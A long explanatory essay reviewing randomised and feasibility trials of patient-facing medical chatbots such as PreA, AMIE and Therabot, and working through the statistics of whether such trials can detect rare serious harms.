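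The recorded times are the most reliable result, as Basu says. Specialists may hurry when they know a chatbot has already taken the history, but they would also know this in ordinary use, so the time saved would still be real. It is harder to tell what the specialists left out.

### Did shorter consultations miss anything?

The trial did not measure whether the diagnoses were right, whether patients had to come back, or whether any were harmed. Basu considers this the most important gap, particularly because the consultations were already so short. He cites a review of 67 countries that found average consultation lengths from under 1 minute to more than 22 minutes. Specialists may previously have used the minute that PreA saved to repeat questions the patient had just answered. Or a specialist may not have thought to ask about weight loss because PreA's tidy report didn't mention it.

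The best evidence against such problems comes from the doctors' notes. Tao and colleagues trained software to tell the notes of 576 PreA patients from those of 300 control patients, but it could not do so reliably. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly either. Tao and colleagues conclude that specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's suggestions. Basu replies that failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists, and that it would be better to record directly when doctors accept, change or reject a suggestion.

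If the notes do show that PreA left decisions unchanged, they also suggest that it didn't improve them. Yet 72 of the 111 specialists said it was useful for their decisions, and most of the 72 particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions. Either the notes were too brief to show the improvement, or the specialists overestimated how much PreA helped them.

PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of the cases checked. Rates of outright disagreement on history, diagnosis and tests ranged from 2.8% to 5.7%. In most of the other cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare. This agreement is a poor test of accuracy, because the specialists had read PreA's suggestions before they wrote their own diagnosis. If a specialist accepted a wrong suggestion, the case would count as agreement.

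Expert graders also scored PreA's reports much higher than the specialists' notes (4.49 against 2.49 out of 5 for diagnosis). Basu points out that some of the notes were blank, and that the reports were designed to be complete, whereas busy doctors wrote the notes for another purpose.

A simulation that the team ran before the trial suggested that chatbots trained on real consultations can learn the shortcuts of overworked doctors. The researchers trained a second version of PreA on recordings of 515 consultations from Chinese clinics, then tested both versions on 300 simulated patients. The second version gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%. The version in the trial did not have this extra training. Instead, the team had refined its instructions with patients, nurses and doctors.

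Basu also raises a concern about fairness. Hospitals with the fewest doctors have the most reason to use a chatbot like PreA, so poor patients could end up talking mainly to software while richer ones keep their time with a doctor. He adds that PreA moves some of the work onto patients. That seems a minor problem here, since patients at these hospitals waited about half an hour anyway.

### Trials in which everyone gets a chatbot

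Much of the same team ran a companion trial for people outside hospital. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,113 people from 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. Everyone consulted the chatbot, P&P Care, about their health. The team randomly chose who would first get short video lessons on using it, including how to start and end a conversation.

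The primary outcome was how well people understood their own health needs, which raters judged from their conversations. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without them, which is encouraging for efforts to teach patients to use chatbots better. People aged 40 or over gained about twice as much as younger ones, and rural participants gained less than urban ones. Even with the lessons, the average stayed below the target of 3.5 that the team had set during development. People who had the lessons also wrote longer conversations, which may have given the raters more signs of understanding to find.

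The trial can't show whether P&P Care is better or worse than a doctor, a web search or nothing. Li and colleagues say they could not include a usual-care arm because primary care doctors were so scarce and many did not want their consultations recorded. This is a real difficulty, and it arises in the places where a chatbot might be most useful. The trial could still have compared immediate access to the chatbot with access a month later, and followed up both groups.

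Li and colleagues also report that all of the chatbot's replies, across more than 2,000 conversations, were safe and free of invented statements. That would be remarkable, and it may partly reflect how strictly their checks defined an error. Checking the replies also can't show what people did after reading them.

Google has run similar comparisons in the United States. In the study by Breda and colleagues, too, everyone got some version of the chatbot. A larger trial of a Fitbit tool called Plan for Care began in November 2025, with a target of 40,000 participants, according to Syfrah. The tool tells people how urgent their symptoms might be and what might be causing them, and prepares a summary for them to take to a doctor. According to the registry copy on Clinical Trials Finder, the trial compares Plan for Care with a "baseline model" of the same tool, and people whose symptoms may relate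 to mental health or pregnancy can't join. Such a trial can show which version works better, but it can't be used to estimate R₀, the risk of harm without the tool.

### AMIE with real patients

AMIE, the Google system that had outperformed doctors in text consultations with patient-actors, interviewed real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025 (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* on 8 October 2026.

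The patients had already booked an urgent appointment, and clinic staff had decided that they did not need emergency care. Up to five days before the visit, each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, who also received the transcript and a summary.

A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it under any of four conditions:

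- The patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with AMIE caused the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

Of the 114 patients who began a conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 of those then saw their doctor. The supervising physicians never stopped a conversation under these rules. In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues describe three conversations that a supervisor corrected or added to. One supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. A third asked about further symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations.

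AMIE may therefore have made errors even though the supervisors didn't stop any conversations. If it should have asked the questions that the third supervisor asked, it made the kind of omission that could be dangerous in another patient. Ninety-eight patients are also too few to rule out occasional serious harm. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health problems and anyone who needed emergency care, so it can't show whether AMIE would avoid ChatGPT Health's most worrying mistakes, which involved emergencies and a suicidal patient.

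AMIE's diagnoses were good. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's record and decided on the final diagnosis. These are the shares of the 98 cases in which AMIE had listed that diagnosis or something very close to it:

| Where the diagnosis appeared in AMIE's list | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 | 75% |
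| Anywhere in the list (up to seven) | 88 | 90% |

In 52 of the cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it relied on doctors' judgement, and many of those doctors had read AMIE's suggestions. If the suggestions influenced them, AMIE's accuracy would look better than it was. AMIE scored somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant. Illnesses that need no test may also be easier to recognise.

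Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. AMIE did well to come close with only a text conversation, since the doctors could read AMIE's transcript, examine the patient and check the medical record. No patient or doctor saw AMIE's treatment plans during the study, so it can't show what would happen if someone followed them.

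The doctors returned surveys for 60 of the visits and had read AMIE's material before 44 of them. They found it helpful in 33 of the 44 and somewhat harmful in one. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after they used AMIE, although fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Patient-actors in the earlier studies had trusted it more. Actors have no private medical history to protect, which is one reason simulations can't establish how patients will behave.

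The researchers also switched models halfway through, after 50 conversations, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the main results combine two systems, each used by no more than about 50 patients.

This was a careful study for a supervised first use. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that conversational AI "can be safe in patients presenting with most urgent care complaints". That is reasonable if it means AI with a physician watching every conversation and correcting mistakes before the patient leaves the call. Few clinics could provide such supervision, since it occupies a physician for the whole conversation. Brodeur and colleagues mention an arrangement that takes less of a physician's time, used for Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A physician must rate each of Mo's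 replies within 15 minutes. But the AMIE results might not apply to a system with less supervision.

The study had no control arm, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' diagnoses or visits. Google, whose parent company paid for the study, has announced a trial that could show this. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) said in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google and Included Health, an American telemedicine provider, would compare Google's AI with standard practice in a randomised trial of patients across the country. The launch still needed approval from an ethics board. In July, the American Hospital Association's article *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (AHA, 2026) still described the planned trial only as the partnership announced in February. As of early December 2026, Google does not seem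 to have published a start date, a primary outcome or any results.

### Did a chatbot relieve symptoms?

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people felt better, whereas the trials described so far measured time, opinions, understanding or diagnoses. It tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College designed to provide psychotherapy. The trial randomly assigned 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks or go on a waiting list.

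Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. People with the other two conditions also improved more with Therabot. If the 3.5-point difference for depression is real, it is large enough to matter to a patient.

The trial needed a control arm because people often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many then improve even without treatment. The waiting-list group improved by 2.6 points. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited Therabot with the whole 6.1-point improvement among its users.

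Because the control group was on a waiting list, it is unclear how much of the remaining 3.5 points came from Therabot's advice and how much from a month of attention and hope. Participants also rated their own symptoms. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations in the raw scores, though the trial's own analysis gave a larger effect of about 0.85. The raw gap is similar to the average exaggeration from lack of blinding, but I don't think that makes the benefit illusory, because the average comes from trials of very different treatments.

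Comparing Therabot with a sham chatbot would help to show how much the therapy itself contributed. Comparing it with a human therapist would test whether it could replace one, and comparing it with ChatGPT would show whether a specially designed chatbot is worth developing. These comparisons may matter little to someone who faces six months without treatment. That person's realistic alternative is a waiting list, and the trial is fairly good evidence that Therabot would be better.

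The evidence on safety is harder to apply outside the trial. According to Brodeur and colleagues, staff monitored all of Therabot's responses and contacted people after an inappropriate reply or an immediate safety concern. This was the right way to test a new therapy on people who might become suicidal, but it means the trial tested Therabot together with these staff. Someone who uses a chatbot on their own has no staff to check its replies or contact them. A four-week trial of 210 people also can't show how often a chatbot would make a severely ill person worse.

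### The trials side by side

These are only some of the trials of patient-facing tools. Ko and colleagues had counted 38 reports on tools for patients and the public by April 2026. The AMIE study was not randomised, but the table includes it for comparison.

| Study | Users | Comparator | Primary outcome | Was harm measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, reception desk | 2,164 people at a Chinese hospital | Nurse alone | Patients' satisfaction | Not among the main outcomes |
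| Heinz and colleagues, Therabot | 210 US adults with mental health symptoms | Waiting list | Change in symptoms | Staff monitored replies and stepped in |
| Tao and colleagues, PreA | 2,069 patients and carers at two Chinese hospitals | Specialist with only age and sex | Consultation length, two ratings | No |
| Li and colleagues, P&P Care | 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces | Same chatbot without lessons | Understanding of own health needs | Only by checking the replies |
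| Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE | 98 patients at a Boston clinic | None | Conversations stopped, their quality, users' experience | By live supervision, with no control arm |
| Schaekermann and Chen, Included Health | Patients across the US (planned) | Standard practice | Not announced | No results yet |

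## Could these trials have detected serious harm?

In the Kenyan trial, a language model made no significant difference to treatment failure, and the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the work, told the public that the tool "was safe". But as Halsey explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025), an ordinary significance test can't give evidence that there is no effect. For example, a trial with ten patients in each arm would usually show no significant difference even if the tool were dangerous.

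The Kenyan trial was large enough to make a big rise in treatment failure look unlikely, but far too small to show that the tool did not increase deaths and hospital admissions.

### How many patients a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two proportions, p₁ with the tool and p₀ without it, the approximate number of patients needed in each arm is

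n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the Kenyan trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The sum in the square brackets is then 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001, so

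n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 patients per arm

Agweyu and colleagues were very optimistic to expect the tool to halve treatment failure. To detect a 13% cut, in line with the fall in treatment errors in Penda's earlier study, the trial would have needed about 43,000 patients per arm. The size of the effect they had hoped for was the main problem, and they acknowledge this. They also attribute some of the uncertainty in their result to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the rate in the control arm was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed.

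### Patients who share a clinician

The formula treats patients as independent of each other, which they aren't in a trial that randomises clinicians. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of patients by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per clinician. The ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. It ranges from 0, when patients of the same clinician have outcomes no more alike than those of any other patients, to 1, when all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome and 90 of them provide no more information than one.

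Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 and about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an ICC of 0.5 / 89, or about 0.006. Differences between clinicians would then account for less than 1% of the variation, but they would still raise the number of patients needed across both arms by half, from about 4,600 to 6,900. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients during follow-up raises it to about 7,700. The target of 9,000 therefore left a little room for error, but with an ICC of 0.02, the trial would have needed about 14,000 patients.

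Clustering also limits how much researchers can learn by running a trial for longer with the same clinicians. At an ICC of 0.006, 90 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 60 independent patients, and 1,000 provide only as much as about 150. However many patients the 103 Kenyan clinicians saw, their trial could not have provided as much information as one with 20,000 independent patients, so a much larger trial would have needed many more clinicians.

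For safety, it matters more whether the trial could have detected an increase in failures. If the tool had raised treatment failure from 2% to 2.5%, the trial would have had only about a 26% chance of finding a significant difference, assuming a design effect of 1.5.

Once a trial has finished, its confidence interval is a better guide to possible harm than its power, because the interval uses the actual results. In the Kenyan trial, the adjusted interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. An increase of 5 per 1,000 therefore looks unlikely, if the adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians was sound.

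### Deaths and hospital admissions

The same trial provides much less information about serious harm. Only 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94. Agweyu and colleagues added this comparison after the trial.

The control arm had about 3.7 of these events per 1,000 patients. At that rate, the interval runs from about 2.6 fewer events per 1,000 patients to about 3.4 more. For a million similar patients, the data are consistent with anything from about 2,600 fewer deaths and admissions to about 3,400 more. Values near the middle fit the data better than the extremes, and the best estimate is slightly in the tool's favour, but a range this wide would not be enough to call a drug safe.

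If the tool had doubled the rate of serious events, from 3.5 to 7 per 1,000, the trial would have had only about an even chance of a significant result, assuming the same design effect. Deaths are even harder to study, since the trial recorded only six. A trial would need nearly 40,000 patients per arm to detect a doubling from 6 to 12 deaths per 10,000, even without clustering.

The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion to the general guideline for reporting trials, says that randomised trials cannot detect differences in uncommon or rare harms. That is true of trials of the usual size, but a few very large trials have detected such differences.

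### When a study records no harm at all

A study with no serious events may seem more reassuring than one with 14 and 17, but it can still leave a substantial risk open. If each patient has the same independent risk p of an event, the chance that none of n patients has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the risk of about

p = 3 / n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. It works for more than about 30 patients. According to Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, the rule is based on a one-sided limit. The usual two-sided 95% interval would give about 3.7 / n.

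In the Boston study of AMIE by Brodeur and colleagues, supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 98 patients' conversations for safety. The upper limit on the true rate of safety stops is therefore 3 / 98, or about one in every 33 conversations (3%). To show that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, physicians would have to watch about 3,000 conversations without stopping one.

The rule of three also applies to the Kenyan reviewers' judgement that the tool had caused none of the serious events. Even if they were right about every patient, zero events among 4,693 patients would not rule out a risk as high as about 6 per 10,000, which is roughly the rate of death from all causes in the trial. The true limit is somewhat higher because the rule does not account for clustering.

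All of this assumes that researchers would notice any harm, but many don't look for it systematically. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that only 2 of 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events. Those two relied mainly on side effects reported by patients or on standard questionnaires, which are unlikely to reveal that a model led a doctor to miss a diagnosis. Phillips and Cornelius (2025), in *Trials special series*, describe the analysis and reporting of harm in trials generally as rudimentary.

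### Deciding how much extra harm to rule out

A non-inferiority trial tests whether any extra risk from a tool is smaller than a margin set in advance. No trial can show that the extra risk is exactly zero, because every confidence interval has some width. If the margin is 5 extra failures per 1,000 patients, the tool passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 5. An interval from 2 fewer failures to 4 more would pass, but one that extended to 6 more would not.

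Let Δ be the margin. If the true risk p is the same in both arms, a trial with 80% power to pass needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

patients per arm. With treatment failure at 2% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, that is 7.84 × 0.0392 / 0.000025, or about 12,300. For serious events at 0.35% and a margin of 0.1 points, it is about 55,000. The table compares these cases with the trial that Agweyu and colleagues planned. The totals in the last column assume the Kenyan design effect of 1.5 and the loss of 10% of patients.

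| What the trial is designed to show | Patients per arm before clustering | Total for both arms after allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure rises from 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 46,000 |
| Treatment failure is no more than 0.5 points higher | 12,300 | 41,000 |
| Serious events double from 0.35% to 0.7% | 6,700 | 22,000 |
| Serious events are no more than 0.1 points higher | 55,000 | 182,000 |

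The Kenyan team reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Shortly after the last patient enrolled, statisticians estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Their estimate was for detecting a difference, while the 110,000 patients (before clustering) in the last row of the table is for ruling one out, so the two figures need not match. But both suggest that the trial needed more than ten times as many patients to settle the question of serious harm.

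The margin depends on how much extra harm would be acceptable, which can't be determined statistically. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft written for medicines, says the margin for a safety comparison should reflect a clinically acceptable increase in risk. It recommends consulting experts or patients' representatives when evidence is sparse. Researchers should not choose an arbitrary margin just because a trial of feasible size could meet it.

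By that standard, even the margin of 0.1 points looks too wide. It would allow up to 1,000 extra deaths and admissions per million patients, which is hard to defend for a tool whose clearest benefits so far are better notes and slightly cheaper antibiotics. But a margin a fifth as large would require 25 times as many patients, or nearly 1.4 million per arm. When no feasible trial of effectiveness can meet an acceptable margin, the agency advises researchers to admit that they can't demonstrate what they wanted to. The same seems right for safety, though researchers can still publish the interval and say how much harm it doesn't rule out.

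Researchers also need to fix the margin and the method of analysis before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose an analysis that lets their tool pass. With a margin of 0.5 points for treatment failure, the tool in the Kenyan trial would have passed on the adjusted result, which had an upper limit of about 0.1 points. It would have failed on the raw counts, which had an upper limit of about 0.7 points even before allowing for clustering.

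Anything that makes the trial arms look more alike, such as badly recorded outcomes or control clinicians who have already used the tool, can also help a harmful tool pass.

### An AI trial built around a safety margin

MASAI, a Swedish study of breast screening, is an example of a trial designed around a safety margin. It tested software that reads mammograms, not a language model. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI arm, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on those scoring 8 to 10. The danger was that a single radiologist, reassured by a low score, would miss a cancer that a second radiologist would have caught.

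In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues planned to enrol 100,000 women. Their primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and they set a margin of a 20% increase. These cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and usually before the next one, generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening.

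They also planned an earlier check, after 80,000 women had joined. Standard screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if the rate in the AI arm had fallen to 3. The AI arm's rate was 6.1, against 5.1 in the control arm, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues concluded that this use of AI was safe, but this was premature because a limit of 3 would have allowed detection to fall by 40%, and they did not yet know the rate of interval cancers.

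The final result supports their conclusion much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women. Interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below the margin of 1.20, so the trial passed. An increase of more than about 3 interval cancers per 10,000 women is therefore unlikely.

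MASAI passed partly because the AI arm did better than the control arm. Lång and colleagues had expected at least 80% power, but if both methods had led to 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, the formula above would require about 220,000 women per arm to reach 80%. With about 53,000 per arm, MASAI would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing, so a tool exactly as safe as existing care could easily have failed, even in one of the largest trials of medical AI.

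The 20% margin is also open to objection. Lång and colleagues chose it after weighing the number of interval cancers against radiologists' workload, so they accepted the risk of some extra missed cancers in return for less work. The European Medicines Agency's draft would not let a drug company justify a wider margin by pointing to advantages it expected elsewhere. A shortage of radiologists also harms patients, so the exchange may have been reasonable, but it would be easier to judge if the researchers had estimated how many patients the saved time would help.

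Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer. But it did rule out an increase of a specified size in an important harm, which the Kenyan trial was not designed to do. This was possible partly because screening has one obvious failure to count, whereas a language model in general practice can fail in hundreds of ways. Agweyu and colleagues say that the right primary outcome for such a general tool is still an open question.

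### Ways to study rarer harms

A trial could instead count a more common event that can lead to serious harm, such as sending home a child with signs of severe pneumonia. If physicians found a potentially serious error in 5% of visits, ruling out an increase of one percentage point would take about 7,400 patients per arm. If 1 in 50 of these errors led to a death or admission, the trial would also rule out more than 0.2 extra serious events per 1,000 patients from errors of this kind, which is a stricter limit than the one that needed 55,000 patients per arm.

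But counting errors works only if errors caused by the model are as dangerous, on average, as the errors clinicians already make. A model might prevent many mistakes that patients would have survived but add a few fatal ones. Error counts are therefore most useful for stopping a bad trial early, as in MASAI's check at 80,000 women, while researchers continue to count deaths and admissions.

Researchers could also enrol patients at higher risk. If 3.5% of patients had a serious event instead of 0.35%, ruling out the same proportional increase would take only about 5,300 patients per arm. But that increase would be 10 extra events per 1,000 patients instead of 1. Ruling out 1 extra event per 1,000 in this group would take about 530,000 patients per arm, because a small increase is harder to detect when more events happen for reasons unrelated to the tool.

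Enrolling high-risk patients therefore helps a trial detect harm mainly if a bad tool harms them more than it harms other people. That is plausible for missed emergencies and wrong drug doses, which a healthy adult is more likely to survive. The Kenyan trial excluded emergencies, and a trial that included them would need closer supervision, at least at first.

Another way to get enough patients is to combine trials. About a dozen the size of the Kenyan one would provide 110,000 patients, although clustering would reduce the information they gave. The trials would have to define and record serious events in the same way, which researchers often fail to do. The CONSORT document cites a review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007, 27% of which gave no information on severe adverse events. Combining trials of different models could also hide one dangerous model among eleven harmless ones.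 It would be better to agree in advance to test the same tool in several countries and to report each country's results separately as well as combined.

The most promising way to detect rare harms is probably to randomise patients within ordinary care and count outcomes from routine records. MASAI did much of this. A computer assigned each woman to an arm after her mammogram, researchers identified cancers through a regional registry, and only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out. The University of Oxford's AgeX trial, which tests extra rounds of breast screening rather than AI, used this approach on a much larger scale. Between 2009 and 2020, it randomly assigned about 20,000 clusters containing 2.8 million younger women. AgeX had no fixed sample size, so recruitment could continue as long as the answer remained seriously uncertain.

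A health service could do something similar by choosing at random which clinics get a language model first. It would need reliable records of deaths and admissions, including those at other hospitals. In Kenya, researchers had to phone patients to find out what had happened to them, which would be very expensive for 100,000 people. The service would also have to delay the tool in enough clinics, for long enough, to compare them with the clinics that already had it.

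Incident reports cost less than such a comparison but can't replace it. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning; 16% of the reports described actual harm. Researchers can learn from such reports about kinds of failure they hadn't thought to look for. But the reports don't show how many patients used the devices without trouble, how many harms went unreported, or how many of the same patients would have been harmed without the devices.

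## Is a randomised trial the right test for a technology that changes so fast?

A trial large enough to show whether AI Consult helps patients might finish too late to be useful. Bilal Mateen, the senior author of the Kenyan trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. His team enrolled 9,691 in 12 weeks, and at that pace enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) states that newer models replace a family of language models every six to nine months.

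Some researchers therefore argue that a conventional trial should not be required before medical AI is used. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, call such trials ill-suited to clinical AI because they take years and test a fixed tool. They write mainly about software that predicts a patient's risk, and say that language models need further methods. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, object to freezing the model at all, since a language model could keep improving through use with new patients and users. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the Oxford trial, takes the opposite view. In the University of Oxford (2026) announcement of the results, Mahdi compares testing chatbots on real users to the clinical trials that new medicines need.

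### How late are the results?

These are the dates of the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues and the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues:

| | Kenyan trial | Oxford trial |
|---|---|---|
| First participant | 22 April 2025 | 21 August 2024 |
| Last participant | 16 July 2025 | 14 October 2024 |
| Journal received the paper | 16 December 2025 | 4 May 2025 |
| Journal accepted the paper | 2 June 2026 | 22 October 2025 |
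| Publication | 26 June 2026 | 9 February 2026 |

When the Kenyan results on GPT-4o came out, OpenAI's product for clinicians already ran on GPT-5.4. But enrolment took only 12 weeks in Kenya and 8 in Oxford. Most of the delay came after the last participant had joined, more than 11 months in one trial and almost 16 in the other. Researchers could avoid much of that delay by posting their results as soon as they finish the analysis. They can do less to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year instead of 14 days.

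Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the delay across the field from a model's release to the publication of a study testing it. Among studies that named a model, the median delay was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 months for preprints. In 62% of the trials, the developer had stopped updating the whole model family. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' longer delay to researchers' choice of model rather than the length of trials, because trials of families still receiving updates were no further behind than other studies.

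That conclusion seems too strong. It depends on only 22 trials, and the measure seems to date a study by the latest release in the model family it names, so a slow trial of an early GPT-4 would look current. A family can also be current when a trial starts and discontinued by the time the results appear. Still, researchers can avoid starting with an old model by choosing the newest one when they register the protocol, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues sensibly suggest.

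### Would a newer model change the result?

A result about an old model can remain useful if the reason for it hasn't changed. In the Oxford trial, people left out symptoms and then omitted the model's correct suggestions from their answers. More medical knowledge in the model would not fix either problem. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but doubt that real users will necessarily benefit.

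Newer models also have some trouble with incomplete accounts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that when a message gave only symptoms, six models from 2026 chose too low a level of care 103 times and too high a level 94 times. When the message also gave findings such as test results, those counts were 34 and 76. Some of these apparent errors came from the scoring, but the pattern suggests the models were less cautious when they had less information.

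*Beyond the algorithm* cites a review of 86 randomised trials of medical AI from 2018 to 2023, in which nearly half of the tools did not improve patient outcomes despite good technical performance. According to Basu, 69% of the trials in that review tested systems that read images, so the failure rate may not apply to language models. But language models could fail for some of the same reasons. Fosset and colleagues describe software that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as a specialist on stored images. In Thai clinics, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out.

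The objection that a trial covers only one tool in one setting is partly right. Basu calls each use of such a tool "time-locked and model-locked". Rosenthal and colleagues add that hospitals may soon run many models that affect one another, making it impractical to test each one alone. However, a study without random assignment also comes from one place and time, and it has confounding too. A health service could instead run a randomised trial of its whole set of AI tools, including updates. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that a changing system can be one arm of a trial with a control group, so they object to frozen models more than to randomisation.

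### What does waiting cost?

The case for moving faster is strongest where care is scarce. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who did not work on the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI may make the biggest difference by giving people timely and consistent access to care. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* says that preventable deaths and errors burden African primary care, and that AI could help if health services introduce it thoughtfully. AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone, based on figures from Penda's 2025 study. Mateen is already working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

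Trials also cost far more than the software. The model in the Kenyan trial cost $0.04 per patient, but the researchers had to screen 17,626 people, phone patients twice and pay doctors to review records. Meanwhile, millions of people ask chatbots about their health without supervision. Requiring a trial before clinics can use a model doesn't protect those people, and it may keep them from a safer, supervised version.

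But if everyone gets a tool at once, nobody can measure R₀, the risk of harm without it. No single clinic would notice if a chatbot caused a few extra deaths per 10,000 patients. Good averages can also hide harm. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that in Penda's earlier safety study, the model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, even though some of it was potentially harmful.

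To see when waiting is worthwhile, suppose that a tool will be in use for five years and that, if everyone had it, it would either prevent or cause 100 deaths a year.

| Policy | If the tool helps | If the tool harms |
|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |
| Give it to everyone now | 500 deaths prevented | 500 deaths caused |
| Give it to a random half for a year, then decide | 450 deaths prevented | 50 deaths caused |

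Let p be the chance that the tool helps. Giving it to everyone now prevents 500p − 500(1 − p) deaths on average, and randomising first prevents 450p − 50(1 − p). Immediate release prevents more deaths on average only if p is above 90%.

This assumes that a one-year trial gives the right answer and that the answer holds for the other four years. If the result were useful for only one year after the trial, immediate release would be better whenever p was above 75%. Rapid change therefore weakens the case for a trial, but a health service would still need to be fairly confident in a tool before skipping the trial, and few tools have enough evidence to justify that confidence.

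### Is it fair to randomise people if you think the tool works?

Equipoise is uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better. Without it, researchers would knowingly give some patients worse care. The usual test is whether informed experts disagree, so a trial can be ethical even if its organisers are convinced that the tool works. Otherwise, a developer's confidence in its product would be enough to rule out any trial of it.

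Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, found a baby's heart defect after a prompt from AI Consult, so she has good reason to value the tool. But patients who were wrongly reassured by a green tick are harder to notice. When the Kenyan trial began, experts could reasonably believe that AI Consult improved clinicians' notes but disagree about whether it improved patients' health.

If a tool has a feature of proven value, such as catching dangerous drug doses, researchers should give that feature to both arms and randomise only the rest. Taking away a tool that clinicians already rely on is harder to justify than not introducing it. Some of the officers in the Kenyan trial's control arm had probably used AI Consult in the previous study.

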